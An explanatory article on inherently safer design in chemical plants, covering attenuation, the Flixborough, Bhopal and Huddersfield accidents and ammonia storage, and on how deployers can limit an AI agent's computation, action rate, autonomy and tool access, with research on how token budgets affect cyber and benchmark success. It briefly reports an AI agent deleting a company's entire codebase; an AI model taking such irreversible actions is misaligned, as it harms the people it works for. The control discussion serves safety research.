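# Making AI systems less hazardous by limiting their computation, speed, autonomy and permitted actions

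## What is attenuation in a chemical plant, and what could be turned down in an AI agent?

Attenuation, also called moderation, makes a chemical plant safer by using a hazardous material in a less hazardous form or running a hazardous process under less severe conditions. Engineers dilute the material, cool it, lower its pressure, or handle it as pellets instead of powder. It is one of a few strategies that chemical engineers call inherently safer design, and it works because the damage a substance does when it escapes can depend heavily on the condition it is in. People who run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can similarly limit a system's computation, slow it down, make it wait for a person's approval, or reduce the number of things it can do. How far the resemblance goes is an open question, and attenuation is much better understood in chemical plants.

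### Hazards and the strategies for avoiding them

Engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses a definition from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, in which a hazard is a physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to harm people, the environment or property. Its examples include the blade of a lawn mower turning at high speed, a cylinder of air compressed to 500 pounds per square inch, and the toxicity of chlorine gas. The hazard belongs to the material or its conditions of use, so removing it requires changing one or the other. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Locking a shed that contains a chlorine cylinder lowers the risk by making a child less likely to open the valve, but the gas is still just as toxic.

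After a cloud of vapour exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, in June 1974, chemical engineers began to study systematically how to avoid hazards. The explosion killed 28 workers, according to Safety+Health's *Inherently Safer Design*. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type held so much raw material because only a small part of it reacted on each pass. The rest went round again and again, on what he called "free rides". The liquid was also hot, under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so any that escaped would immediately turn to vapour and spray. The principal cause of the disaster was a badly engineered bypass. But Murphy and Ackroyd note in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the release would have done much less damage if the plant had held less cyclohexane, if the liquid had not been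 above its atmospheric boiling point, or if the control room had been further away.

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which was published the following year. According to Hendershot's account in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), Kletz argued that designers had been accepting a process's hazards and then adding equipment to manage them. He wanted them to ask first whether the plant needed large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether something less hazardous would do, and whether the high temperature or pressure was necessary. He originally wrote of "intrinsically safer" plants but later changed the word to "inherently" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for certain equipment.

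Kletz sorted the possible changes of design into strategies, most of which have since acquired plainer names:

- Intensification (now "minimise"): keep so little of the hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it leaks.
- Substitution: use a safer material or reaction, such as a solid chlorinating agent in a swimming pool in place of cylinders of chlorine gas.
- Attenuation (now "moderate"): use the hazardous material in a less hazardous form.
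- Elimination of hazardous equipment or operations (roughly the modern "simplify"): take out whatever the plant does not need, since every extra part can fail and every extra step invites a mistake.
- Limitation of effects: choose reaction conditions, or restrict the available energy, so that an accident cannot go far.

Unlike substitution and intensification, attenuation keeps the hazardous material, in the same quantity if necessary. The CEP article lists dilution, refrigeration and a switch to a process that runs at less hazardous conditions. Hendershot adds a change of physical form, such as handling plastics as pellets or granules instead of fine powder, which can form explosive dust clouds. Murphy and Ackroyd, who call attenuation moderation, say it does not remove the hazard but reduces its frequency or impact. This is compatible with CEP's definition of inherent safety, under which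 designers eliminate or greatly reduce hazards rather than merely control them, if a hazard can be made smaller without being removed. Diluted ammonia is still toxic, but the worst cloud that a spill can make is smaller, whether or not any alarm works.

### Four kinds of safety measure

Engineers classify safety measures by what has to go right for them to work. Hendershot illustrates each kind with an example found on or near a lawn mower.

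An inherent safety measure removes a hazard or shrinks it, so that less harm is possible even if every protective device fails. A string trimmer cuts grass without a sharp, rapidly rotating blade, so there is no blade to guard against. (Sheep or goats would also do, Hendershot remarks, though keeping animals has safety issues too.)

A passive safeguard is a barrier that works without sensing anything or moving. The mower's deck, the housing over the blade, keeps hands and feet away from the blade but doesn't slow it down.

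An active safeguard, such as an alarm, an interlock or a software check, must detect a condition and act on it. For example, many mowers have a "dead man" switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.

A procedural safeguard is a rule or routine that people must follow. For example, operators are trained to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses, and they have to remember to put them on.

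Inherent measures are usually the most reliable, followed by passive, active and procedural ones. In the mower example, the trimmer has no blade, so nothing has to work to protect the user from one. The deck protects the user only if it is still bolted on, the switch has to sense a released handle and respond, and the shoes depend on a person's habit of wearing them. Kletz made the same point about fire. Water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive and needs no turning on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. The inherent measure is to use a material that does not burn, which removes the possibility of fire.

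The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could count as inherent or passive, and the CEP article treats the label as unimportant so long as the design is appropriate. That is sensible advice for the engineer who owns the plant. It serves people less well when they depend on a measure while someone else is in control, because measures also differ in how easily people can undo them. Under the CEP's demanding definition, a reduction is inherent only if it is so fundamental to the design that nobody can change or defeat it without changing the process.

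### How milder conditions shrink an accident

Dynamite is the oldest standard example of attenuation. Nitroglycerine is an oily liquid that can explode when knocked. The knock compresses small gas bubbles in the liquid, which heat up sharply, and an explosion can start from these hot spots. In 1867 Alfred Nobel found that he could absorb the liquid in a porous solid that doesn't take part in the explosion. The solid cushions blows, keeps the liquid from running or pooling, and draws off some of the heat before a hot spot can spread. This makes an accidental explosion less likely, though the nitroglycerine keeps all its energy and a detonator will still release it.

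Attenuation mostly reduces the size of an ammonia accident. Ammonia is a gas at ordinary temperatures. *NH3 Storage* (Betteridge, 2023) gives 400 parts per million in air as the level of severe irritation and 2,000 as a level that can kill in under half an hour. According to *Ammonia* (Roosendans, 2023), industry sells it either as a solution, usually 28% ammonia in water, or as pure (anhydrous) ammonia, liquefied by pressure or cooling.

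Diluting ammonia with water reduces the hazard because ammonia evaporates less readily from the solution. At 25°C, pure liquid ammonia has a vapour pressure of about 10 bar, ten times atmospheric pressure, so it boils violently when its container is opened. The vapour pressure of a 28% solution is below atmospheric pressure at that temperature, so a spill forms a pool and ammonia evaporates from its surface. A tonne of the solution also contains only 280 kilograms of ammonia. Hendershot describes a neutralisation process in which switching from anhydrous ammonia to the 28% solution cut the downwind distance of a hazardous vapour cloud by a factor of up to 10, depending on the weather and the exact conditions of the leak.

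Refrigeration cools the ammonia but leaves it pure. An operator can keep ammonia liquid at air temperature in a strong, closed pressure vessel, or can cool it to its boiling point and store it at close to atmospheric pressure. Roosendans gives the boiling point at atmospheric pressure as −33.1°C. Betteridge shows a 50-ton pressurised tank with a design pressure of 21.6 bar and a 10,000-ton refrigerated tank with double walls for insulation.

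Suppose that a tank at 25°C springs a leak. Outside the tank the liquid is 58 degrees above its boiling point, and it cannot remain liquid at that temperature. Part of it turns to vapour at once, which engineers call flashing. The heat for this comes from the liquid itself, so the liquid cools as it flashes, and the flashing stops when the temperature has fallen to the boiling point. The heat given up by the cooling liquid must equal the heat taken up by the part that vaporises, which yields a simple estimate:

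share that flashes ≈ *c* × (*T* − *T*b) / *L*

Here *c* is the heat capacity of the liquid (the heat that warms one kilogram by one degree), *T* the storage temperature, *T*b the boiling point, and *L* the latent heat (the heat that turns one kilogram of liquid at its boiling point into vapour). Using standard values for ammonia, *c* averages about 4.6 kilojoules per kilogram per degree over this range, and *L* is about 1,370 kilojoules per kilogram. The fraction that evaporates is therefore 4.6 × 58 / 1,370 = 0.195, so roughly a fifth of the leak, or 195 kilograms in every tonne, becomes gas almost immediately. This estimate is slightly high because liquid that has already evaporated no longer needs cooling. Correcting for that gives about 18%.

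Each degree above the boiling point adds about a third of a percentage point to the share of a leak that flashes. If ammonia were stored at 0°C, about 11% of a leak would flash, and at −33°C almost none would. Ammonia's high latent heat keeps these shares down. ASHRAE (2010), the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, puts it at nine times that of R-12, an older refrigerant.

More of the liquid gets into the air than the fifth that flashes. The flashing violently breaks up the liquid around it into droplets, many of which drift off with the gas and evaporate on the way. Kletz described this spray in his account of Flixborough.

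Lower pressure also slows the leak. The vapour in the warm tank is at about 9 bar above atmospheric pressure. In the refrigerated tank the vapour is close to atmospheric pressure, so mainly the weight of the liquid above a hole pushes ammonia out. Ten metres of cold ammonia adds about 0.7 bar. Because the flow of liquid through a hole grows with the square root of the pressure difference, the warm tank loses ammonia between three and four times as fast through a hole of the same size. The ammonia that leaks from the cold tank also mostly stays on the ground at first.

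The pool of cold ammonia draws heat from the ground and the air, and evaporates as fast as that heat arrives. In *A Safer Management of Ammonia*, Dharmavaram reports field tests from 2022, which he describes as the first to spill refrigerated ammonia on dry land or water. His team released cold ammonia for about six minutes into a bund, the walled basin that catches spills around a tank. The concrete floor fell from 18°C to about −34°C almost at once, then cooled to −60°C before warming again. The ammonia evaporated fast at first, then slowed because the chilled concrete had little heat left to supply. Forty-five metres downwind, the team measured 300 parts per million or less. By the second hour, the concentration there had dropped below 150 parts per million, the guideline level above which an hour's exposure can cause irreversible injury.

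When ammonia was spilled on water, the water absorbed more than half of it. The rest rose as a brief puff, in which the concentration was at first higher than over concrete but peaked for only a few seconds. Dharmavaram heads process safety at Air Products, an industrial-gas company, and writes as an advocate of a larger ammonia trade, but the result on concrete matches what the heat balance predicts. It holds for ammonia that is cold when it escapes, so the refrigeration must have been running.

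### What a deployer can turn down in an AI agent

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are learned numbers, many billions of them in large models. Developers train the model by running it on enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model with their own settings. Many recent models also generate reasoning, which is working text that comes before the answer and is often much longer.

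An agent is a model run in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and the model produces an instruction for an action. Software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as new text, and the model produces the next instruction. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops the loop. The model acts through tools, which are programs it can call. World Economic Forum (2025) lists web search, code execution, data retrieval and API calls (requests from one program to another). The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its limits.

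Agents can do damage that a chatbot's text alone does not. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the incident as an example of irreversible actions that users had not anticipated. In engineering terms, the hazard had two parts, as it does with a tank of ammonia. One was the thing itself, a model that could produce a delete command. The other was the conditions of its use, a connection to a system that would execute the command. Changing the model means retraining it or choosing another one. The conditions are easier to change, and four of them can be turned down.

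The inference budget is the most computation a model may use on one task, usually measured in tokens, turns of the agent's loop, time or money. A smaller budget makes the model reason less before it acts, or makes the agent stop sooner.

The action rate is the number of actions an agent takes per unit of time. It matters because oversight takes time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies delays in monitoring and intervention as a reason otherwise valid controls can be ineffective.

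An agent's autonomy level is how far it may proceed without a person's involvement. It ranges from a person approving every step to nobody checking until the work is done. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns grow with autonomy, as people cede control of a system's behaviour to the system. Autonomy is different from ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a robotic lawn mower as an example of high autonomy without generality or intelligence.

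An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. A deployer can shrink it by removing tools or limiting what they can access or change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this sandboxing and gives the example of an agent that cannot freely post to the internet or edit a computer's files.

### An analogy still to be tested

No published work appears to map attenuation onto AI systems, though several papers that draw on safety engineering come close. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) applied the phrase "inherently safe design" to machine learning, but used it to mean making models interpretable and excluding input features with no causal relation to the outcome. Neither involves running a model under milder conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes eliminating hazards the first line of defence for advanced AI. Where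 that fails, it turns to reducing the likelihood or severity of harm, with guardrails and further training as its examples. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that designing a system without points of hazard is better than controlling the risk afterwards, and that AI research and development pay too little attention to design at this level.

Other authors discuss such limits without the comparison to chemistry. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats an agent's level of autonomy and the scope of its deployment as design parameters that a developer can adjust, much as a process engineer treats temperature and pressure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 of "stunting" an AI system, for example by limiting its intellectual faculties. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026)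 repeats his objections that a stunted system is less useful and that stunting it does nothing to stop somebody else's unstunted one. Chemical engineers are familiar with the first problem. The CEP article observes that the property that makes a material hazardous may also make it useful, as with gasoline.

Some of the four limits match attenuation better than others. Lowering the action rate is a fair match for lowering pressure, since both reduce how much can happen before someone intervenes. A smaller inference budget resembles dilution, because the same model has less computation to use on each task. Removing a tool altogether is closer to Kletz's elimination of hazardous operations, and requiring human approval resembles a procedural safeguard. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison alone whether any of the limits should be called inherent.

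A larger difference is that nobody can yet calculate how much a given token budget or list of permissions would reduce the harm an agent could do. An engineer who knows three properties of ammonia can calculate, before the tank is built, how much of a leak will flash at any storage temperature. A model, unlike ammonia, may find another route to the same result when one is blocked. The corresponding figures for AI have to come from experiments on particular models at particular settings.

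## When does milder operation fail to make a chemical plant safer?

Refrigerated ammonia is less hazardous than warm ammonia only while it stays cold, and the refrigeration can stop working or someone can switch it off. Some processes also become more dangerous when they run too cold, and cooling equipment can leak or contaminate what it cools.

### When the refrigeration is off

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tonnes of toxic vapour over nearby homes. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, ranks it as the worst accident recorded in the chemical industry. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000.

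The tank held methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that the plant made to turn into an insecticide. MIC boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), companies store it between −10 and 0°C so that it produces little vapour and doesn't start reacting with itself, which also releases heat. The Bhopal plant cooled its MIC by pumping it through heat exchangers connected to a refrigeration unit. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the investigation by the American parent company, Union Carbide, gives the normal temperature as around 0°C. The refrigeration was out of use from June 1984, and the MIC stood at about 15 to 20°C until December. Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, always kept its MIC at 5°C or below.

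On the night of 2 December, between 450 and 900 kilograms of water entered a tank that held 41 tonnes of MIC. The heat of the first reaction sped up the ones that followed, and the contents eventually passed 200°C. Union Carbide's investigators concluded that MIC at 0°C would have reacted more slowly and left considerably more time for corrective action. Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, on a campaign website for the survivors, quotes this conclusion against the company.

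Chemists often assume that a reaction roughly doubles in speed for every 10°C of warming. By that rule, the water and MIC started reacting three to four times as fast as they would have at 0°C. A working refrigeration unit would also have removed heat. According to JRC, the European Commission's research centre, a thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates more heat than the equipment can remove. The Bhopal unit was rated at 30 tons of refrigeration, or about 105 kilowatts. If MIC has a heat capacity typical of organic liquids, about 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the unit could have cooled 41 tonnes by four or five degrees an hour. That might have contained a slow reaction in its early stages, but it was far too little for the later ones.

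When the refrigeration went out of service, staff also disconnected the tank's temperature alarm, and nobody reset it for a warmer tank. At 11 p.m. an operator read the tank's pressure as 1.7 bar, up from 1.1 bar forty minutes earlier but still within the normal range. The scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas was on standby, and the flare that should have burned it was out of service for maintenance. Extra time would have helped only if someone had noticed the reaction and had working equipment to deal with it. Still, Loss Prevention Bulletin judges that the loss of refrigeration removed much of the plant's "room for error".

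Accounts of what happened to the refrigeration unit differ. Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that it was shut down, and the company's report, as Jayaprakash quotes it, describes it as "made non-operational". HSE describes the unit as decommissioned and treats this as a modification of the plant. The National Research Council writes that the refrigeration had been moved to another area of the plant. These accounts could all be true of different stages, but the difference affects how quickly anyone could have restored the cooling, since operators can restart a unit that is switched off but not one that has been moved elsewhere.

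The reason for the shutdown is harder to establish. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) describes a plant that had come to rely on workarounds, where the circulation pumps were unreliable and a workaround was suggested as the proper response to losing the MIC refrigeration. This doesn't settle whether the refrigeration unit broke down or managers chose to stop it. In the Los Angeles Times report *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* (March 1985), Union Carbide executives acknowledged that the unit had been off for five months, in violation of company standards. They also said that the parent company left most safety matters to its Indian subsidiary and didn't know of problems at the plant. Jayaprakash finds it strange that managers abroad could have been unaware for so long. Whatever the reason for the shutdown, the plant could keep operating without refrigeration,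 and it was still making MIC in October.

Other changes would not have depended on a machine. Kletz pointed out that storing MIC was convenient but not essential, and that many companies drastically reduced their stocks after Bhopal. IChemE describes a process that makes the same insecticide without producing MIC, by combining the same raw materials in a different order, though it costs more to run.

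The problem also occurs on a small scale. Washington State University's *Laboratory Refrigerators and Freezers* warns that if a refrigerator loses power, toxic or flammable vapours may escape and some chemicals may decompose violently as they warm.

### When colder is more dangerous

In a semi-batch reactor, operators put one ingredient in the vessel and slowly feed in another. The reaction heats the mixture, and water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. If the reaction is quick, each portion of feed reacts almost as soon as it arrives, so an operator who sees the temperature climbing can stop the heating by stopping the feed.

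If the vessel gets too cold, the operator loses that control:

1. The reaction slows down, but the feed keeps arriving at the same rate.
2. Unreacted feed accumulates. Because little of it is reacting, it gives off little heat and the temperature stays low.
3. Something warms the mixture. This may be a fault, or just the slow reaction itself.
4. The accumulated material reacts faster as it warms, which warms it further. The reaction rate rises roughly exponentially with temperature, whereas the heat that the jacket removes rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the cooling water.
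5. Stopping the feed no longer helps, because the material is already in the vessel. If the mixture gets hot enough, other reactions may start, including decompositions that produce gas.

Engineers estimate the danger by asking how hot the mixture would get if cooling failed and everything in the vessel reacted:

highest temperature = *T* + *a* × Δ*T*

Here *T* is the temperature when cooling fails, *a* is the share of the reaction's heat not yet released, and Δ*T* is the temperature rise the whole reaction would cause without cooling. Running colder lowers *T* but can raise *a*Δ*T* by a larger amount.

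Partington and Waldram (2001), in *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate*, fed nitrosylsulphuric acid into a mixture of an amine and sulphuric acid at three temperatures and measured the share of the heat that appeared after the feed had ended. It was about 17% at 50°C, 28% at 40°C and 80% at 30°C. If the whole reaction would warm the mixture by 100°C (an illustrative figure) and cooling failed at the end of the feed, the batch at 50°C could reach 67°C, the batch at 40°C could reach 68°C, and the batch at 30°C could reach 110°C.

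They made these measurements because a reactor had exploded. Holliday Dyes and Chemicals, in Huddersfield, England, had run the process for several years without incident, making more than 100 batches a year. Operators normally added the NSA over five hours and kept the 2.3-cubic-metre reactor between 30 and 40°C. On 9 June 1996 the batch overheated to 50°C. The operators stopped the feed and cooled the reactor, but they cooled it too far and resumed feeding at 25°C. The cold NSA lowered the temperature to about 21°C. The temperature then rose continuously to 60°C, the last reading, and shortly afterwards the reactor burst. The lid flew about 150 metres and hit an office wall. The explosion happened on a Sunday morning, and nobody was hurt.

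Partington and Waldram estimated from a computer simulation that about 30% of the NSA had accumulated unreacted. Low temperature was probably not the only cause, since the plant reported adding 75% of the NSA in two and a quarter hours, about 1.7 times the usual average rate.

The intended reaction released heat and produced a diazonium salt, which can decompose and release more heat, along with gas. In a laboratory test without cooling, a sustained decomposition began at about 56°C and ended at 301°C. In another test, the researchers injected NSA into the mixture at 30°C, the lowest temperature that the plant's instructions allowed, and the heat of the intended reaction triggered the violent decomposition in less than ten minutes.

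Even so, overcooling doesn't fully explain the explosion. The plant's temperature rose from 21 to 60°C in about an hour, and the simulation reproduced this only when the researchers added a steady 34 kilowatts of heat to the effect of the accumulated NSA. Steam from a leaking or open valve could have supplied that heat. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a July 2018 safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says more cautiously that the accumulation "might not have been sufficient", but notes that it made the reactor more vulnerable. Both the 30% and the 34 kilowatts are estimates for a plant with rudimentary records, where nobody logged the temperature of the cooling water. Partington also worked for the company. The laboratory heat measurements described below are stronger evidence than this reconstruction.

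Overcooling is dangerous only in some reactors. Steensma and Westerterp (1991), in *Thermally Safe Operation of a Semibatch Reactor for Liquid-Liquid Reactions*, modelled reactions between ingredients in two liquids that don't mix, like oil and water. Starting a batch colder than its coolant widened the range of conditions in which unreacted ingredients could build up dangerously. But for fast reactions, this buildup was a problem only if the ingredient that had to cross into the other liquid barely dissolved in it. Otherwise the reaction generally kept up with the feed.

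In their model, a stopped stirrer can also have the same effect as a cold vessel. If the feed continues while the stirrer is off, restarting the stirrer mixes the ingredients all at once. The mixture could then warm by about 0.1°C per second, faster than ordinary cooling can handle.

For these reasons, AIChE tells plant staff to treat the lower temperature limit as seriously as the upper one. It adds that cold can freeze or thicken liquids, or make solids settle out. When Holliday rebuilt its plant, it installed a metering pump so that nobody could add the NSA too quickly. It also installed automatic trips and a new reactor that could quickly drop its contents into a quench tank if the temperature went outside its limits.

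### When the cooling equipment adds hazards

Refrigeration needs compressors, pumps, heat exchangers and pipes. Kletz noted that compressors often leak, and cautioned that inherently safer designs do not make a plant completely safe.

A refrigeration circuit can bring back the high pressure that cold storage was meant to avoid. Heat leaks slowly into a refrigerated ammonia tank and boils off some of the ammonia. A plant can reliquefy the vapour by compressing it until it condenses at the temperature of the surrounding air. At 25°C that takes about 10 bar, the same pressure as in a warm storage tank.

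An alert from the EPA, the American environmental regulator, lists causes of ammonia releases at refrigeration plants, including leaking shaft and valve seals, corroded pipes, impacts from vehicles or equipment, and sudden pressure surges. Some explosions involved ammonia contaminated with lubricating oil. *Ammonia Refrigeration*, from the American workplace safety agency OSHA, reports that such releases have injured and killed employees. Both documents cover plants that use ammonia to cool other things, but a refrigerated ammonia store can have the same kinds of seals, valves and pressurised pipes.

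Leaks from a refrigeration circuit matter most when the store it cools is small. About a fifth of any ammonia that leaks at 25°C turns to vapour at once, so a circuit containing 200 kilograms of warm liquid ammonia would immediately release about 40 kilograms of vapour if it leaked completely. That is negligible beside the 2,000 tonnes that a 10,000-tonne store could release at once if kept warm. But a warm one-tonne tank could release only about 200 kilograms at once, so the circuit would add a fifth of the vapour that refrigeration had prevented. If the circuit were also more than five times as likely to leak as the tank, refrigeration would increase the average amount of vapour released.

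Low temperatures and coolants can cause problems of their own. The UK's Health and Safety Executive advises designers to check that a cryogenic system would not get cold enough to weaken the equipment if its controls failed. At Bhopal, the designers avoided using water as the coolant because a leak could have let it into the methyl isocyanate.

Staff came to use water around the tanks anyway, after a series of changes that Bloch and Vaughen trace to a different safety system, a constant flow of nitrogen that kept air out of the tanks to prevent fire. Because nitrogen also prevents rust, the plant's engineers used ordinary steel for the vent pipes instead of the stainless steel in Union Carbide's standard. Later, the plant stopped using its transfer pumps, presumably because they were unreliable, and used nitrogen pressure to push the MIC out. To do this, operators had to close the vent valves,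 which stopped nitrogen flowing through the pipes. The pipes rusted, the rust turned MIC vapour into a solid that blocked them, and staff began washing them out with water.

Bloch and Vaughen argue that flushing a blocked vent valve could have let water into the tank. Union Carbide also considered whether someone had added the water through the nitrogen line, by accident or on purpose. HSE regards the exact point of entry as uncertain.

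### Four tests for a milder condition

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any milder condition.

1. Does the reduction in hazard survive the failure of every control? A spill of 28% ammonia solution gives off less vapour than pure ammonia even if the plant has lost power. MIC stays near 0°C only while its refrigeration works. A large insulated tank is somewhere in between, since it stays cold for a while after the machinery stops.

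2. How easily can someone reverse it? At Bhopal it was enough to take one system out of use, and the plant could carry on production. A plant that uses ammonia solution would have to buy pure ammonia and install a pressure vessel or refrigerated tank to store it.

3. Does it shrink the total possible harm, or only the rate at which harm happens? Cooling the MIC would have left all 41 tonnes in the tank, so its value depended largely on what people could do with the extra time. Dilution is a less obvious case. Each tonne of 28% solution holds less ammonia, but a process that needs the same amount of ammonia will use 3.6 times as many tonnes. The site may therefore hold as much ammonia as before, although a spill will release it more slowly.

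4. Does it create another hazard? Overcooling can leave unreacted material in a reactor, and refrigeration adds machinery that can leak. Even dilution has a cost of this kind, because a site that receives its ammonia as a 28% solution needs more than three times as many tanker deliveries, and operators have to connect and disconnect a hose for each one.

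## How much capability does a cap on computation remove?

Researchers measure how much capability an inference budget removes by running a model under different budgets and counting the tasks it solves. In most of these tests, halving a large budget lowers the success rate by a few percentage points or less. Tight budgets lower it much more, but an agent can often recover part of the loss by trying again, and newer models do more within the same budget.

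### Ways to impose a cap

The mildest cap is an effort setting. Many commercial models offer a few levels that change how long the model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. Testers often add firmer limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran Anthropic's models at a level called "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and limited both to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

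A deployer can also limit a whole run by having the software around the agent count tokens, turns, minutes or dollars and stop the loop at a set limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks in which agents change real software projects, testers have allowed between 50 and 250 turns, and the benchmark's creators also set a limit of $2. There is no fixed rate for converting between these units. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that an agent on these tasks uses about 473,000 tokens in 50 turns but 16 million in 250, or about 34 times the tokens for five times the turns. Token use grows faster than turns probably because the model rereads a growing record of its earlier steps at every turn.

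If a limit cuts off a model in the middle of its reasoning, the deployer gets no answer. Budget forcing avoids this. When the reasoning reaches its budget, the software adds a marker that ends it, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out. For programming tasks, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) opens a block of code instead. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The method can also lengthen reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a version in which the software suppresses the model's own end marker and adds "Wait".

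Cutting a model off at a token limit may remove less capability than it seems to. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on graduate-level science questions with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The limit cut off 96% of its answers. When the researchers made the model answer from its unfinished reasoning, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. The same step added only 9 points on competition mathematics, so the model did need more tokens for those problems.

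Developers can also train a model to keep to a requested length. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) took L1, a small model that other researchers had trained this way, and trained it further on prompts ending "Think for n tokens", with n picked at random up to 4,000. The original L1's accuracy on science questions and on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, rose steadily as the requested length increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Its accuracy on competition mathematics levelled off at about 2,000 tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues report that models without such training largely ignore a budget stated in the prompt.

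Training can also build a cap into a model unintentionally. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and to save money they cut off long attempts, which then earn no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and tested it on competition mathematics. Before the training, it solved 9.2% of the problems with 8,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000. Afterwards, it solved 50.4% with 8,000 and 56.5% with 64,000. A version trained with a 4,000-token limit solved no more problems at 64,000 tokens when the researchers kept telling it to continue reasoning.

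This limit is in the weights, so it doesn't depend on a setting. But the same training made the model five times as successful within the small budget, which makes small budgets less reliable for keeping models weak. The loss was much smaller outside mathematics. At 64,000 tokens, the model's scores fell by about two points on the science questions and one point on programming.

### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

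The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with the security company Irregular to measure how computation budgets affect potentially dangerous work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how each organisation ran part of its private collection of cyber tasks on leading models released by the end of November 2025. Testers had usually stopped agents early because older models soon lost track of their work and gained little from longer runs. For this study, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, software condensed the record of each run as it grew.

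Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's long runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few.

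AISI cautions that the tests covered only cyber tasks and that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the software around them.

To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, which is 4.64 doublings. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, then:

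gain per doubling = (30 − 5) / log₂(50 / 2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens would therefore lower the success rate from 30% to 24.6%, and halving it again would lower it to 19.2%. To halve the original success rate to 15%, the deployer would have to cut the budget to about 7 million tokens, a seventh of its original size. Each halving removes the same 5.4 points, which is a much larger share of the success rate when the budget is already small. If the trend held at such small budgets, a cut from 2 million tokens to 1 million would lower the success rate from 5% to zero.

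A real cap might remove less capability than such a curve suggests. AISI counted the successes that agents had reached by each point in a long run, and an agent allowed 50 million tokens may explore at length before committing to an approach. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that people and agents may work differently if they know their budget in advance, but says nobody knows how large this effect is.

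### Budgets in other kinds of work

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, repeated the exercise outside cyber security. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with budgets well above what testers normally use. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of doublings, which assumes that the gain was spread evenly across them.

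| Benchmark | Kind of work | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks through typed commands | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
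| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Answers to health questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | Less than 0.1 |

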